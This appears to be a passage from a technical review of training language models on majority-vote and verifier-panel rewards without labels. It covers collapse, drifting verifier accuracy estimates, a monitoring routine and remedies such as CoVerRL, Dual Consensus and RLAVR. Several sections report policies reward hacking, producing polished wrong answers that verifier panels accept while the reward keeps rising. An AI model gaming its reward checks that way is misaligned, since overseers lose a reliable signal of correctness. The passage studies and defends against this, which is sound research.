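| Policy | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +18.7 | +10.5 |
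| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | +32.1 | +12.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +3.9 |

Llama learned the eight problems fastest and improved least on others, which suggests memorising. But saturation time isn't a precise guide. The general Qwen model saturated in little more than half the time of the mathematical one and still gained more on MATH-500. (An appendix table puts its gain even higher, at 42.6 points.)

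Results with wrong labels split along similar lines. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, but Llama got worse on those subjects, and Qwen got worse on graph puzzles, once 50% of labels were wrong. On mathematics, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same rising curve however many labels were wrong, so the damage could not be detected from the reward.

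Without labels, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting, and a reward for the policy's own confidence led to collapse in every setting.

The failing Llama models produced more varied responses than the Qwen models. The two also differed in faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning supports the final answer. A language model acting as judge found that Llama's correct answers in mathematics often came after reasoning that didn't justify them. These measurements used only eight prompts per checkpoint, with 16 responses each.

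A further experiment used a single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Base. The model could learn from majority votes after fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions. Extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics strengthened the effect. The experiment is better evidence than a comparison between model families, but it doesn't isolate faithfulness as the cause, because training on long reasoning changes a model in many other ways.

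### When collapse comes

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on ground-truth labels. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards based on the policy's own outputs and tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples. The policy eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The one stable policy in Rahman et al.'s study may not have trained for long enough to collapse.

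Over 600 steps, policies trained on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse, but those trained on 512 or more did. The policy trained on 32 problems diverged from the original model by 0.057, about half as much as the one trained on 512. In another run, nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong, yet accuracy on other problems improved. This may be partly because prompt-specific errors do little harm, as Wilson and colleagues found. Majority voting is therefore safer for adapting a policy to a small set of questions than for long training on a large one.

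He and colleagues propose predicting how well a model will respond to training from its Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the ground-truth rewards. This happens when nearly all the responses agree on wrong answers. Seven models, trained with settings chosen to hasten collapse, reached this point between steps 14 and 195. Models that collapsed later also gained more from training on ground-truth labels, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

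This test needs labels to check whether rewards are correct, although the paper describes it as label-free. It does save compute. It would be a poor alarm for collapse, though, because it would go off when almost nothing could still be saved.

A model's earlier training also affected whether it collapsed. The share of correct rewards stayed above 80% throughout training for a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning, but fell to nearly zero by step 200 for a base model from the same family. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40.

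He and colleagues expect external rewards to scale better, because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy improves. Their own test used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The policy checked its own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The share of correct rewards dipped at around step 200 as the policy exploited the checks, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7B model went from just over 60% to more than 80%. But the base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts.

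This is encouraging for tasks that are easy to check, but it provides little evidence about a panel of reward models and judges. Because such a panel is separate from the policy, the policy can't change the panel's votes just by becoming more consistent, but it can still learn which wrong responses the panel accepts.

### Accuracy estimates go stale

Suppose three verifiers make mistakes independently, and each accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. Each also accepts 90% of polished wrong responses, which it can't distinguish from correct ones. Polished wrong responses are rare at first, but training makes them common because they are easier to learn than correct solutions. The last three rows show what the moment method would estimate from the votes alone, given unlimited data.

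| | Before training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 40% | 60% |
| Polished wrong responses | 3% | 30% |
| Ordinary wrong responses | 57% | 10% |
| True specificity of each verifier | 86% | 30% |
| Correct share of unanimously accepted responses | 93% | 67% |
| Estimated base rate | 43% | 90% |
| Estimated specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated correct share of unanimous acceptances | 99.8% | 99.98% |

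The estimates made before training are badly out of date by the later stage, and re-estimating from new votes doesn't help. The method treats correct and polished responses as one group, so the new estimates wrongly show that the verifiers are as good as ever and that the policy has improved enormously. Re-estimation can correct for an ordinary change in the base rate, but only labels or a verifier with different weaknesses can reveal this kind of drift.

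Researchers found this problem in reward models before anyone trained on estimated verifier accuracies. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on groups of reward models. The policies exploited groups less than single models, especially when a group's members came from different pretraining runs, but they still produced responses that every member scored too highly.

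Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *From the Inside Out*, where they weight a policy's votes by confidence scores. The scores drifted for about the first 100 steps as the policy changed, so they shift old scores by the change in the average before reusing them. A trainer could do the same with a reward model whose scores all drift upwards, but it wouldn't help with the polished mistakes, where the verifiers' behaviour stays the same and the mix of responses changes.

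Evidence from a single verifier also favours updating it during training. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one of the remedies below, trains a verifier alongside the policy. Training only the policy lowered average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks from 36.9% to 33.4%, barely above the 33.1% from plain majority voting. The verifier was weak to begin with, so accuracy may have dropped because the verifier never improved rather than because it went out of date.

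### A monitoring routine

No single measurement can show that training is healthy, and most measurements that need no labels can look good during a collapse. A trainer can take the following measurements on a fixed set of held-out prompts.

| Reading | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the policy's answers, and among the verifiers | rises while labelled accuracy doesn't | the policy is becoming consistent, not correct |
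| Variety of final answers | one answer spreads across unrelated prompts | collapse towards a fixed answer |
| Response length | sudden fall, or steady growth towards the limit | empty or repetitive responses, or a length bias in the panel |
| Re-estimated accuracies and base rate | base rate rises much faster than labelled accuracy | the verifiers share a mistake that the policy has learned |
| Verifier kept out of the reward | its scores stall while the panel's rise | the policy is exploiting the panel |
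| Small labelled set | accuracy falls, or unanimous acceptances become less reliable | the reward no longer tracks correctness |

Agreement is hard to interpret on its own because it also rises in successful training. A widening gap between agreement and accuracy is a more useful warning. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 AIME 2024 questions and tracked the share of responses that gave the majority answer. This share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with true labels, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, once agreement had reached its ceiling.

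Variety among answers to a single prompt has the same weakness, because a policy that has learned to solve a problem will give one answer to it, just as a collapsed policy will. Variety across prompts is a better signal, since no single answer should account for much more than its usual share in a mixed set of problems. If 0 goes from 3% of final answers to 30%, the trainer should stop the run at once, without waiting for labels. A program can also check whether the final answer matches the last result in the reasoning, which would have caught the sucrose case.

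Whether responses get shorter or longer helps identify the fault. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, while rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition. Verifiers that write out their reasoning need the same monitoring. When Pan and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in one model, its responses shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps, and its checks became verdicts without explanation, such as "The answer is correct".

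The trainer should look at the re-estimated sensitivity and specificity separately. Pan and colleagues also trained a verifier without balancing its examples, and it learned to reject everything. Its specificity approached 100%, but its sensitivity was near zero, and the accuracy of the policy's revised answers fell from about 45% to almost zero. When the policy's accuracy is near 0% or 100%, a sudden jump in the estimates may only be noise.

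The verifier kept out of training should be a different kind from those in the panel, for example a solver if the panel consists of reward models. If it shares the panel's weaknesses, its scores will rise along with the panel's. When the scores diverge, the trainer can pause and label about 50 responses that the panel accepts and the outside verifier rejects. If most are wrong, the policy is exploiting the panel. If most are correct, the outside verifier is making the errors, perhaps because the policy has found a method it doesn't recognise.

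The final decision to stop training should depend on accuracy on the labelled set. About 200 problems with reference answers would be enough, separate from any labels used to adjust the panel. A reasonable rule is to stop and return to the best checkpoint when accuracy is more than five points below its best on two checks in a row, since five points is nearly twice the standard error calculated earlier for 200 problems. Sampling several responses per problem reduces the noise. Training should also stop if accuracy has been flat for a long time while the reward keeps rising, since continuing then brings only risk.

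How often to check depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, so with checks every 50 steps, the first would have come after the collapse. Checking every ten steps is safer early in a run with a new policy or panel, and every 50 may be enough once training has been steady for a few hundred steps. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is usually better than lowering the learning rate and continuing, because a policy whose responses all agree gets no reward signal that could repair it.

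### Three remedies

*CoVerRL* adds a check on the majority answer. The policy writes 32 responses to a problem and then, acting as verifier, judges up to eight of those that reached the majority answer. If it rejects at least half of these, the method drops the problem. The policy also trains as a verifier, treating the majority answer as correct and the rarest as wrong. It then trains to revise the responses it rejected.

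During training, the share of wrong responses that the verifier caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it wrongly rejected about 5% of correct ones throughout, so its J rose from about 0.17 to 0.45. The share of correct rewards fell from 95% to 80% with plain majority voting but stayed above 90% with *CoVerRL*. Dropping problems with weak agreement helped only at first, because training soon made the policy's answers agree on nearly every problem.

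Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, hold two votes. After the usual 16 responses, they take a temporary copy of the policy and apply one training step that makes its favourite tokens less probable. The copy writes 16 more responses. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its two vote shares, *a* and *b*:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the first vote and 20% of the second, and the correct answer gets 35% and 45%. Their scores are 0.30 and 0.39, so the correct answer becomes the pseudo-label although it lost the first vote. This works only if the extra step reduces support for wrong answers more than for correct ones. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the same wrong answer wins both votes.

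The harmonic mean may contribute little to the method's accuracy. Replacing it with an ordinary majority vote lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 56.3% to 56.0%. The method leaves out the second set of responses while agreement is low, and always training on both sets instead lowered accuracy to 53.4%.

The third remedy is to obtain ground-truth labels for some prompts. Wang and colleagues do this in reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards (RLAVR), described earlier, which also drops other prompts whose pseudo-labels look unreliable. The table compares the remedies by average accuracy. Each study used its own benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

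| Remedy | Policy | Untrained | Majority vote | With remedy | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoVerRL*, first attempt | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | – |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | – |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | – |
| *Dual Consensus* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
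| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| RLAVR, 20% labelled | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9% | 23.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| | Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4% | 36.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Pan and colleagues' headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points are for revised answers, while the gains on first attempts are 2.7 to 3.8 points. Their majority-vote runs used a tighter limit on updates, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. There is also no run trained on labels, so the remaining gap to label-based training is unknown.

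*Dual Consensus* nearly matches training on labels for the two smaller policies. For the largest, it recovers 70% of the gain from training on labels, while majority voting recovers 62%. For a policy of the same size, RLAVR recovers 95% and majority voting 58%. Wang and colleagues try to use the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures probably leave out much of the collapse that followed in the majority-vote runs.

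For a trainer with a label budget, their most useful result is that labelling a random 20% of prompts and using majority answers for the rest did no better on average than using no labels. The largest policy scored 35.5% with the labels and 36.5% without them. The wrong pseudo-labels on the other prompts still caused a collapse, and training only on the randomly labelled prompts worked better. A trainer who adds labels therefore also needs to remove doubtful pseudo-labels. For the smallest policy, their method matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.

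All three remedies start from the policy's own majority answer, so their figures don't directly apply to a panel of outside verifiers. Selective labeling looks easiest to transfer. A panel already gives a probability for each response, so a trainer could drop the uncertain ones and use labels for prompts where a mistake would change the advantages most. Unanimous acceptances would still need the separate audit described earlier.
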